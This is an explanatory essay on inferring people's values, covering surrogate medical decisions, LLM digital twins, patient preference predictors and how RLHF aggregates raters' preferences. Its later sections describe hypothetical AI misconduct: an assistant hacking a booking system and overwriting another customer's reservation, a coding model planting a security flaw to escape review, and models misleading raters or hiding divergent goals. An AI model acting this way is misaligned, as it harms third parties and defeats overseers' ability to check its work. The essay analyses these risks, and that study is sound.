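Benjamin Franklin's *Autobiography* describes a persona that may have become real. Franklin made a list of virtues and added humility when a friend told him he was proud. He admitted he could not boast of acquiring "the reality of this virtue", though he did well with "the appearance of it". He stopped using words like "certainly" and began his opinions with "I conceive" or "I imagine". He wrote that this went against his nature at first but became so habitual that perhaps nobody had heard him say anything dogmatic for fifty years.

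A sceptic can reply that the *Autobiography* is a performance, and that Franklin was being charming when he admitted to faking humility. Franklin also wrote that he had kept a small book in which he marked each day's faults with black spots. If he did, he was holding himself to the standard when there was nobody to impress. A French friend, the physician Pierre Cabanis, reported having held the book, so the story doesn't depend entirely on Franklin's word, though Franklin must have shown it to him.

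## How accurate such inferences are when they can be checked

Researchers can't ask the dead whether an inference about their values is right, so they measure how often such inferences are right by studying living people. They have someone predict what a person will say or choose, then ask that person the same question. Many of these tests involve patients' relatives, because doctors rely on them for substituted judgment, which means deciding for an incapacitated patient as that patient would have decided.

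Even a living person's answer is an imperfect standard. Researchers can't ask unconscious patients what they want, so they ask people who can still answer what they would want in an imaginary illness. A healthy man who says he would refuse a ventilator may feel differently when he can't breathe. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, point out that asking patients after they recover doesn't solve the problem, because their answers may differ from what they would have said before they fell ill. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably.

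A correct prediction doesn't show that the predictor understands the person's values. A wife may correctly predict that her husband would refuse a ventilator but misunderstand his reasons.

### What relatives know

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the results of a review of 16 studies. Patients said which treatments they would want in imaginary situations, and the person who would decide for them, usually a relative, separately predicted their answers. One question was whether doctors should try to restart the heart of a patient who has been in a coma for months after a stroke and is unlikely to wake up. Across 151 situations and 19,526 pairs of answers, the predictions were right about 68% of the time.

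Relatives who had discussed treatment with the patient were no more accurate than those who hadn't, and people the patient had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin whom state law would appoint. Shalowitz and colleagues did not know why. Conversations about treatment may be too general. For example, if a mother says she never wants to be a burden, her daughter still has to guess whether she would want a course of antibiotics.

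Shalowitz and colleagues also tried a simple rule that uses no information about the patient. It predicts that people want life-saving treatment if they would have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and don't want it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the two methods, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the relatives 78.4%. Both did better than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.

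Relatives may still know something about the patient. They may recognise some unusual patients whom the rule gets wrong, and make mistakes about ordinary patients whom it gets right. But an average accuracy of 78% doesn't show whether this happens, and neither does any other average that leaves out how often people give the same answer.

### Why 96% agreement can mean very little

Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013), in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department and the relative, partner or friend who came with each of them. None of the patients was there for a stroke. The patient and the companion separately considered four imaginary strokes, and the companion also rated how sure they were that the patient had made the same choice. The pairs agreed 76.5% of the time.

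The study gives the number of pairs behind each result, so it is possible to work out how a stranger would have done by always giving the more common answer:

| Choice offered | Companion agreed with patient | Stranger giving the common answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 0.18 |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 0.07 |
| Drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% | 0.11 |
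| Drug or a trial that favours whichever treatment is doing better | 49% | 58% | −0.02 |

The stranger beats the companions every time, and would be right 81% of the time overall. The companions' 96% agreement with patients in the first scenario is only slightly better than chance. Patient and companion both chose the drug in 191 pairs and both refused it in one. Overall, 97.5% of the patients and 97.5% of the companions chose the drug, so if they had answered at random in those proportions, they would have agreed about 95.1% of the time (0.975 × 0.975 + 0.025 × 0.025). Kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for lucky matches, is therefore (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18.

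Bryant and colleagues warn that kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly everyone gives the same answer. They think another statistic, AC1, may be more meaningful. It is 0.96 for the first scenario and 0.63 for the third. The right statistic depends on the purpose. The 96% can reassure a doctor who only wants to give patients the treatment they would choose. Someone who wants to know whether companions understand a particular patient would learn more from the five patients who refused the drug. Only one of their companions predicted the refusal, though five people are too few for a firm conclusion.

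The last scenario is a better test of personal knowledge because the patients were more evenly divided. The companions did about as well as a coin toss, yet rated their certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on average. The scenario was complicated, and the companions may have done poorly partly because some patients had no settled preference to predict.

### Guessing a relative's priorities

Most of these studies use yes-or-no questions, but Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate’s decision-making is inadequate*, tested something closer to values. They recruited 90 pairs of spouses, siblings, or parents and children through a hospital in Riyadh. Each person sorted 47 statements about the end of life from lowest to highest priority, first for themselves and then as they thought their relative would.

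People's guesses about a relative's priorities correlated at 0.68 with their own priorities and 0.42 with the relative's. (A correlation of 1 means two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Once Hammami and colleagues adjusted for the guesser's own priorities, the correlation with the relative's fell to 0.26. Much of the apparent knowledge of the relative was therefore projection that happened to be right because families tend to share values.

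Someone who knows little about a brother's wishes may do better by projecting their own onto him than by guessing at random. But projection fails for a relative who is unlike the rest of the family, and the guesser may not notice. Average confidence was 3.35 out of 4, and more confident participants were only slightly more accurate. The participants were also fairly young, 35 on average, and most were in good health, so some may never have thought much about the end of their own lives.

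### Digital twins and the people they copy

Researchers can run the same kind of test on digital twins, language models that answer as a particular person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) is the best-known attempt. Its twins drew on two-hour interviews with about 1,000 people. According to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, the twins reproduced the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

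That figure is the twins' accuracy divided by people's consistency in repeating their own answers, not the share of answers the twins got right. In an invented example, a woman repeats 80% of her answers after two weeks and her twin matches 68% of them, so the twin's score is 68 / 80, or 85%. Dividing by her consistency is fair because a twin shouldn't be expected to match her answers better than she does herself. But questions that most people answer alike still raise the score.

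*Synthetic Personalities* reports later figures from the same project. Twins with an interview scored 83%, those with an interview and survey answers scored 86%, and those with only demographic facts, such as age and sex, scored 74%. The best twins scored only 66% on economic games, in which people bargain over money or decide how far to trust each other. Those games require people to give something up, so they are probably a better test of values than an opinion survey.

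A second group built digital twins from Twin-2K-500, the survey of more than two thousand Americans. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives their accuracy as 71.7%, or about 88% of the participants' own consistency. The twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the real participants.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave these twins a harder test. They invited the people behind the Twin-2K-500 data to take part in 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, such as how willing they were to share an article or apply for a job. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then answered the same questions as each of 1,784 participants, using that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Peng and colleagues also ran the model with less information:

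| What the model was given | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of a possible six, so its accuracy is 0.83. Random answers score 0.629. The model's accuracy was 0.014 higher with the 500 answers than with no personal information, and it was not statistically significantly higher than with 14 demographic facts.

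The correlation measures whether the twins of people who give higher answers also give higher answers. Peng and colleagues explain how this differs from accuracy with an example of two people who have similar demographics and rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins given only the demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins given full information might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one, so the two pairs are equally accurate, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control.

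The correlation matters more than accuracy for interpreting values, because someone who describes every subject as a typical person of their age and class can be fairly accurate without having learned anything about any of them. The 500 answers did raise the correlation, from 0.145 to 0.197, but it was still low. Squaring 0.197 gives about 0.04, so the twins' answers accounted for roughly 4% of the differences between people.

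### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found five systematic differences between the twins and the people:

- **Too little variety.** The twins' answers were less spread out than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of the model with no personal information than to those of the real person.
- **Stereotyping.** The twins' answers were closer still to those of twins that had only demographic facts.
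- **Uneven accuracy.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
- **Shared opinions.** Twins expressed more trust in other people than the participants did, and were more accepting of algorithms in hiring.
- **Too much knowledge and logic.** Twins tended to give perfect answers to factual questions, and were less prone to some well-known errors of judgement.

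Of these problems, the shared opinions are the most serious for inferring values. Where the record says little about a person, the model's own tendencies fill the gap, much as a biographer's values can, and the result still looks like a description of that person. Correlations were also lower on political questions and on questions where one answer would make a person look good.

Poor data may explain part of the result. Peng and colleagues trained a standard statistical model on the same 500 answers, plus up to 650 other participants' responses to each new question. The correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers stayed below 0.29. Even with this large advantage, the model did not do much better, which suggests that a long general survey contains limited information about how someone will answer an unrelated question.

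### Are people simply inconsistent?

Perhaps no interpreter could do much better, because people's answers are partly random. Ahn, Mao and Lee checked this in *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026), using the part of Twin-2K-500 in which the same people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. They first subtracted the average answer to each question, leaving only how each person differed from it.

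About 61% of that variation was stable from one occasion to the next. Most of the stable part was specific to particular questions, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander, and very little came from a general habit of giving high or low answers. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58%.

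This is discouraging for anyone who wants to infer values from a general record, since a person's values are largely a matter of how much they care about particular things. But if the person once answered the exact question an interpreter is asking, that answer is far better evidence than a model's extrapolation from everything else they said.

Ahn and colleagues also tried predicting that everyone would give the average answer. This baseline beat the language models in all four datasets. They found six earlier papers that compared predictions with individuals' answers across several questions, and none reported this baseline.

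The twins did contain some information specific to each person. When Ahn and colleagues reassigned each person's predictions to someone else in the same study, the share of individual differences the model explained fell from 4.4% to almost nothing. The model also predicted which policies people supported better than it predicted answers to most other questions. These results suggest that such twins capture a little about the person, and that the usual accuracy scores greatly overstate how much.

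### Other models tested in 2026

Changing the model has not helped much so far. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best results from GPT-4.1 with random variation turned off, which raised the correlation to 0.232.

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used the Twin-2K-500 data to test digital twins built on six models: DeepSeek V3-0324, V3.1 and V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen 2.5 Max. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks they were no better than random answers might produce. When asked about a risky vaccine that about 45% of people typically refuse, twins from five of the models refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time.

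In a further experiment, Zhang and Ma gave models, including Qwen 3.5 Plus, different sets of information from which to predict answers to a personality questionnaire. The models did nearly as well with only the information closely related to personality as with everything available, but much worse with only demographics. Like Ahn and colleagues' results, this suggests that the relevance of the information matters more than its quantity.

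The November 2026 evaluation, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, is closer to a biographer's task because its models used people's writing. GPT-4, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B each processed the Facebook posts of 125 people, then filled in a 60-question personality test as each of them. On openness to experience, which the test scores from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from the general population. That improvement may not have come from the posts, because Gemma and Llama were off by only 0.47 without them.

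GPT-4 was also much less accurate for some users than for others, which can't be seen from the average. Its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Despite a respectable average, an interpreter with errors like these would describe a conventional person as fairly adventurous.

These results probably understate what is possible. A typical user's posts came to about 870 words, far less than most biographers have. GPT-4 is an old model and the other three are small. None of these evaluations included the strongest models of late 2026, so they don't establish how well those models would do with a large archive of letters.

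### Predicting a patient's choice

The strongest practical reason to build systems that predict patients' choices is that relatives predict them so poorly. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed one such system, a patient preference predictor, in 2014. It would predict an incapacitated patient's choice from how people of similar age, religion, education and so on answered a large survey about hypothetical illnesses.

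*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working version, which was trained on data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. It predicted whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped, and was right up to 70.6% of the time, more often than the participants' own partners. How much of that accuracy came from information about individuals again depends on the base rate. If 65% of the participants wanted resuscitation (an invented figure), always predicting yes would have been right 65% of the time, less than six points below the program's best result.

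Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind relies on other people's preferences, and so fails to respect the patient's own reasons. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes to answer this objection by further training a language model on one patient's emails, blog posts, medical records and perhaps even browsing history. It describes a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her. Most women like her might refuse feeding, but her own writing could indicate that she would accept it.

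In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that such a model is never worth using. If the patient's files include a clear statement about the treatment, her family and doctors should read that statement. If they include nothing relevant, the model will rely on patterns from other people's text while sounding like her. Training also removes the date of a remark, whom she was talking to and whether she was joking. Marchegiani would instead use AI to find relevant passages in the patient's files and present them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against the treatment. The family and doctors would then interpret them.

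Marchegiani's argument is convincing about clear statements, but less so about indirect evidence. Suppose the young woman never mentioned feeding tubes, but had nursed a dying grandmother, turned down a risky operation and written often about her faith. No single piece of this evidence would show whether she would want a feeding tube, but together they may make one answer more likely. Connecting her faith to feeding tubes does rely on patterns in other people's lives, as Marchegiani could object, but so does any inference from conduct to values, including the husband's.

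The experiments favour Marchegiani's proposal for now. Ahn and colleagues found that people's earlier answers to the same question were far more informative than a model's predictions. Two models that other researchers had trained further on human answers also recovered less of the question-specific part than the original models. Training a model on a patient's files may therefore be a poor way to use them.

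A program that searches a patient's writings could mislead a family through which accurate quotations it selects, just as a biographer can, and it can't retrieve what the patient never wrote down. For Stephan, the invented patient with the infected foot, it would find his old remark about being immobile, with its date, but nothing about his grandchild. Those results would still be more useful than a fluent refusal in his voice.

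### The proponents' reply

Earp and colleagues published their 2026 reply in April, a month before Marchegiani's article, so it answers earlier critics. They respond to the complaint that a language model's answer can change with the wording of a question by saying that people's answers do too. They accept that nobody can fully validate predictions about patients who can't speak, but point out that the same is true of relatives' predictions. They want researchers to compare all the methods on the same imaginary scenarios and, where possible, to study people who are about to lose capacity, asking them before and, if they recover, afterwards.

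The proposed comparison is fair, and a predictor wouldn't have to be very good to match the relatives. Earp and colleagues are less persuasive when they cite the 85% from the interview study as a sign that language models could predict medical preferences. Twins given only demographic facts scored 74% in that study, and the survey wasn't about treatment. Marchegiani adds that the study's model was given the whole interview when it answered, whereas the proposed predictor would have been trained on the patient's files.

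Tests on more relevant choices have given mixed results. Cheng found in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that GPT-4 correctly predicted people's treatment choices from their earlier ones about 70% of the time. In one experiment, its accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off. But Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues say in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that earlier results of about 70% came from data in which people's preferences were much alike, so it is unclear whether the model can tell one patient's preferences from another's.

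*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) addressed that question with moral decisions. Giving language models 20 of a person's choices hardly improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 choices was right 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also say they were undecided. The choices evidently contained information about the person that the language models did not use. For a patient who had answered a few dozen well-chosen questions in advance, a simple fitted model might therefore be better than a digital twin.

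A predictor can also score highly by influencing the person. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page about a prototype in Singapore, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and the system. In Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, Kenny Choo, one of the researchers, warned against treating this agreement as a measure of success, because people may go along with an agreeable program. In about 12% of cases, the program opposed a participant's first choice and the participant then switched to the program's choice. Such influence may help someone planning ahead, but to test prediction, researchers have to record the person's answer before showing them the program's.

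### What a fair test needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an interpreter, human or machine, can infer people's values from their letters. She recruits 200 living people who have kept their letters and has each of them choose between a better-paid job and one near their parents. The letters must not mention the choice. The choice should also be new, because a language model may have been trained on the published results of a famous experiment. Peng and colleagues' twins strongly tended to accept default options in a classic study of that effect, but not in a new one.

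She then needs to know how well someone could do without reading the letters. If 160 of the 200 people choose the job near their parents, an interpreter who predicts this for everyone will be right 80% of the time. Suppose a second interpreter reads the letters and correctly identifies 30 of the 40 people who would take the money, but wrongly expects 35 of the others to take it too. This interpreter predicts 155 of the 200 choices correctly, or 77.5%. The second interpreter is less accurate than the first but has a kappa of about 0.43, compared with 0 for the first, because only the second can tell the two kinds of people apart.

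For answers on a scale, the researcher can correlate predicted and actual answers across people, separately for each question. She can also give the interpreter the wrong person's letters and check that the predictions get worse. Asking everyone the same questions again a month later would show how much of each answer was stable enough to predict. Choices with real stakes would help too, since people may claim more devotion to their parents than they show when a salary depends on the choice.

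Even then, her volunteers' letters would be more complete than most dead people's. She could ask each volunteer to remove whatever they would want burned, and measure how much worse the predictions become.

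## What this means for training AI on human data

AI developers also infer values from a record. A language model learns first from text that people happened to write and somebody happened to keep, then from paid raters' judgements of its answers. Developers usually want to please millions of people rather than understand one, but they can make several of the same mistakes as a biographer.

### Whose judgements, and when

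A language model has far fewer raters than users. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rate answers for InstructGPT. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that a reward model must generalise from the answers raters saw to new answers, from the prompts they saw to new prompts, and from the raters to everyone else. A biographer takes a similar risk when she generalises from the letters that survived.

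The finished models don't resemble any national population. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 language models with about 95,000 people who took part in the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022, using 150,000 queries per model and placing models and people on the same ten scales, such as power, tradition and benevolence. Most models were further from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. Many also varied less in their answers than the people of any country did, which is less surprising because asking one model repeatedly is more like asking one person repeatedly than like polling a nation. Zhang and colleagues attribute these differences to the training that makes models stable and controllable, but the comparison with people doesn't show how much comes from that training and how much from the original text.

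These differences can affect everyday advice. Chen and colleagues gave three models 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to move to a city or stay in a small town. All three tended to favour exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. About 92.5% of their choices stayed the same when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

Raters also have to judge an answer before they know its consequences. In an example from Dragan, a user asks for a table at a full restaurant, and the model hacks the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. *RLHS* (2025) argues that immediate feedback can train models to mislead, because a model can influence what a rater expects to happen. It proposes simulating the consequences before collecting the rating. In its experiments, this served users' underlying interests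 better than immediate feedback did. However, the simulation comes from an AI model, so it can be wrong.

Raters also have an audience, since a company pays them and checks their work. They may choose the answer that best fits the instructions even when they prefer the other one. Their ratings are then better evidence of the instructions than of their values.

Ratings also go out of date. Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 1996, compared with 71% in 2023. A reward model trained on perfectly representative raters in 1996 would have learned that year's majority view and continued to reflect it until it was retrained. Developers have to keep collecting new ratings to track such changes, an option that a biographer of a dead person doesn't have.

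### When raters disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but isn't in the data the reward model receives, such as the rater's income, the day of the week, or which of two sets of instructions she was following. In the paper's invented example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to say less about the grant, which slightly helps most students but badly hurts the poorer ones.

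Suppose 80 of 100 students are well off and each loses 1 point by reading about the grant, while the other 20 each gain 20 points. Including the information raises the students' average by 3.2 points. But 80% of them prefer the answer without it, so the Bradley-Terry model gives that answer a score 1.39 higher, the natural logarithm of 80/20. If the poorer students gained only 2 points each, including the information would lower the average by 0.4 points, but the ratings would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data.

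The score describes a hypothetical user whose tastes best explain everyone's choices at once, not any of the 100 students. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls this user "mythical".

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count when there are more than two. Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating another option. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to give each option any score.

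*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and three rank blue first, then red, then green. A colour gets one point each time a person prefers it to another colour. Red gets 5 points against green and 2 against blue, for a total of 7. Blue gets 3 points against each of the others, for a total of 6. Red wins, although three of the five people like blue best.

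Two small changes to the example reverse the result:

| Rankings used | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's real ranking | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| Real rankings, with green removed | 2 | 3 | – |
| Blue's three supporters pretend to like red least | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Green is nobody's favourite, but red wins only because green is an option. If the third option had been a slightly darker red, the same five rankings would still make sense, and red would have beaten blue only because a near-copy of red was included. Language models often produce many rewordings of one answer, so this could easily happen in training. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as neighbours.

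The last row shows that raters can gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. Few paid raters would know enough to try it, but an organised group of users might. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove the incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows her ranking. This gives nobody a reason to lie, but the person picked may have unusual preferences.

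### Work since 2023

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains some rule for combining people's preferences, whether or not its designers chose one. Recruiting more raters doesn't remove the need for such a rule. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result that, as the number of raters grows, majority preferences become almost certain to contain a cycle. For example, most people might prefer A to B, most B to C, and most C to A, even if each person's preferences are consistent. No set of scores can represent such a cycle.

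A real reward model can't score each answer independently, because changing its parameters to fit one comparison affects many others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this restriction can make the model rank two answers the wrong way round even when every rater agrees on which is better.

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss from pooling by dividing the best average benefit any model could have provided by the average benefit the trained model provides. In the worst case, this ratio depends on β, which sets how closely people's choices follow their rewards. When β is large, standard training can produce a ratio of at least about β. The ratio can grow exponentially with β if the model must also stay close to its starting point, as developers usually require.

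An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback keeps the factor to about β/2. Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee better if each person makes only one comparison. Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat more than half the time, rather than giving each answer a score. It would therefore choose blue in the colour example. But 80% of the students would vote against information about the Pell Grant, so Nash learning would leave it out too.

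Asking each rater for two comparisons instead of one may reveal more about what raters value. With one comparison each, a population in which nobody cares about the choice can produce the same data as one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can, under certain conditions, reveal how many people of each type there are, because they show which preferences the same person holds. How long a rater takes to decide may also indicate how strongly she feels.

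### The value or the feature that came with it

A system can also misread a single person whose choices are consistent. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) gives the example of a patient who always picks doctors who take time to explain the options, and who all happen to practice family medicine. An assistant could infer from her choices that she wants a say in her treatment, or that she likes family doctors, in which case it might steer her away from a surgeon who explains things well.

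Their benchmark recreates this coincidence on purpose. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user, who might always prefer a formally worded option that avoids harm over an informally worded one that promotes justice. The model then has to predict which the user would choose if the option that avoids harm were worded informally and the one that promotes justice formally.

Across about 105,000 trials, nine models followed the value only 30% of the time and the surface feature the rest of the time. The best model followed the value in 40% of trials and the worst in 23%. Giving a model 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the average to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they often mentioned the surface features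 in their reasoning.

The 30% shows which explanation the models tend to choose when two fit equally well. It doesn't show that they were wrong, because a user who always chose formal language may have cared about formality. In a separate check, people predicted the expected choice 91% of the time, but Ashkinaze and colleagues had told them which value the user preferred, so this doesn't show that people would have inferred it from the examples. The models saw the examples in a prompt instead of learning from them in training, and all date from April 2025 or earlier, so the newest models may do better. Still, the benchmark makes it hard to assume that a system will identify the value without help, and it suggests that developers need examples that separate the value from the feature, as the donor's anonymous gift separated music from reputation.

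### Acting on a mistaken inference

If a biographer wrongly concludes that a man cared mainly about money, her readers will believe something false. An AI system that acts for him on the same conclusion may sell a house he wanted to keep. The system will also tend to choose the options it has overrated most. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 possible plans. It correctly scores 999 of them between 0 and 10, but it gives a score of 50 to one that would be disastrous. A random choice has a one in 1,000 chance of being the disastrous plan, but a system that picks the highest score will choose it every time.

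Training can magnify small errors too. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised formula, an answer's probability after training is proportional to its original probability multiplied by exp(strength × score), where strength is how hard the developer optimises. If two answers start out equally likely and one mistakenly scores 0.1 higher, that answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at a strength of 10, and about 22,000 times as likely at a strength of 100. A low strength limits the damage, but it also limits how much the model learns from the raters' sound judgements.

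Dragan describes a hypothetical coding model that gets good feedback whenever people deploy the code it writes. It learns to produce code that people deploy, which at first looks much like producing good code. Later its developers give it more access and check less of its work. The highest-scoring action might then be to plant a security flaw that lets the model deploy code without review. Dragan also mentions a real experiment in which training on human feedback made a model look better to its human evaluators while its actual performance got worse.

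Critics often object that a model clever enough to plant the flaw would know that nobody wanted it to. Dragan agrees that it would. She used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would destroy a house of cards because it didn't know that people care about such things. Google's Gemini now knows that they do. But developers train models on ratings and have no reliable way to make a model pursue what it knows people want. A model that knew its goal differed from its developers' goal would also have a reason to hide what it was doing.

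### Asking people who can answer

The users of an AI system can answer questions, correct it and change their minds, whereas James Smithson could not explain his bequest to the Senate. Assistance games make use of this. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues described one version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in 2016. A person and a machine share the goal of maximising the same reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine can therefore do better by learning from what she says and does, and she has a reason to teach it.

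Suppose an assistant is 80% sure that its owner wants it to delete her old photographs. Deleting them gains 10 points if she does and loses 100 if she doesn't, so deleting them without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 points. Asking first loses 1 point for the time it takes her but avoids the mistake, so it has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 points, and the assistant should ask.

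By the same calculation, it should stop asking once it is more than 99% sure. This is sensible if its confidence is justified. But if it has the wrong model of how she makes decisions, it may become 99.5% sure of something false and delete the photographs without asking her.

An assistant can learn faster by asking questions to which its rival explanations predict different answers. It could ask the patient whether she would see a surgeon who explained everything well. But she may not know, or may say what sounds sensible. The question can also influence her answer, and a system that adapts to her may gradually change what she wants. Halpern and colleagues note that personalised models can narrow the information people see and reinforce the views they already hold. If that happens, her later approval is poor evidence that the system served her well. Her answers are also behaviour, so the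 assistant still needs normative assumptions to interpret them.

Developers also have far more data than biographers, which nearly eliminates errors due to chance but doesn't correct for the absence of people who never wrote anything down or of reasons the ratings leave out. A million students rating the admissions chatbot would give the Pell Grant the same low score as a hundred would.

### Borrowing from courts and historians

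Courts make their task easier by asking a narrow question, and AI developers can do the same. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply when those of OpenAI, outside developers and users conflict. It also covers instructions that leave out details, which the model should fill in while carefully controlling side effects. Working out what a user meant by "book me a hotel near the station" requires inferring her intention, which is much easier than inferring her values.

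The Model Spec also relies on defaults. Users and developers can override most of its guidelines, within limits that OpenAI sets, according to the company's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. These defaults work like the intestacy rules, except that a company writes them instead of a legislature. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) object that companies often make such choices with little openness or public input. They want AI systems to treat the law as a minimum standard, although somebody would still have to decide which country's law applied. Under that standard, an AI sales assistant would not commit fraud, however strong the evidence that its user would welcome the money.

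Courts demand stronger proof before they rewrite a will, and the assistant in the photograph example similarly needs more confidence when the penalty for a mistake is larger. If the penalty were 10,000 points instead of 100, the assistant would have to be 99.99% sure before acting without asking. This offers little protection if the assistant is badly overconfident, so there is a case for flat prohibitions as well. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the document Anthropic uses to guide Claude includes hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with bioweapons. Like the signing rules for wills, a flat ban will sometimes give the wrong result, but it doesn't depend on anyone weighing the evidence correctly.

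Opposing advocates are harder to reproduce. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed training AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. One system could argue that a user would want her photographs deleted, and the other that she would not. But two copies of one model may share the same blind spots, whereas Claire Pearce's children, in the Brooklyn garden case, had different interests and different knowledge of the property. On the Deep Value Benchmark, pairs of models from one developer gave the same answer 77% of the time, and pairs from different developers 72%, so using another developer's model might add only a little independence.

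Stating uncertainty is easier to transfer, and there is some evidence that it works. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to give each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. The range is wide when hidden context makes the ratings conflict. They used an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the model's training data didn't show which. On jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Using the low end of each answer's range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This method penalizes answers that divide raters, which is right for weapons instructions but could be wrong for information that a minority badly needs.

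### Do developers need to know anyone's values?

Developers arguably don't need to infer people's values. Most requests to a chatbot are for translations, recipes and the like, and a model can handle these well by predicting which answers people will like, without inferring why they like them. For harder cases, developers can write down principles and train the model to follow them, much as people obey laws without working out the values of everyone the laws protect. Azar reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, both to create examples and to rank responses. Anyone can read a written principle and object to it, which is much harder to do with the scores inside a reward model.

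This argument is strong for familiar tasks, especially when somebody checks the results and can undo mistakes, but weaker for new situations, where predictions based on past approval are least reliable. The user would have approved of the hacked restaurant booking.

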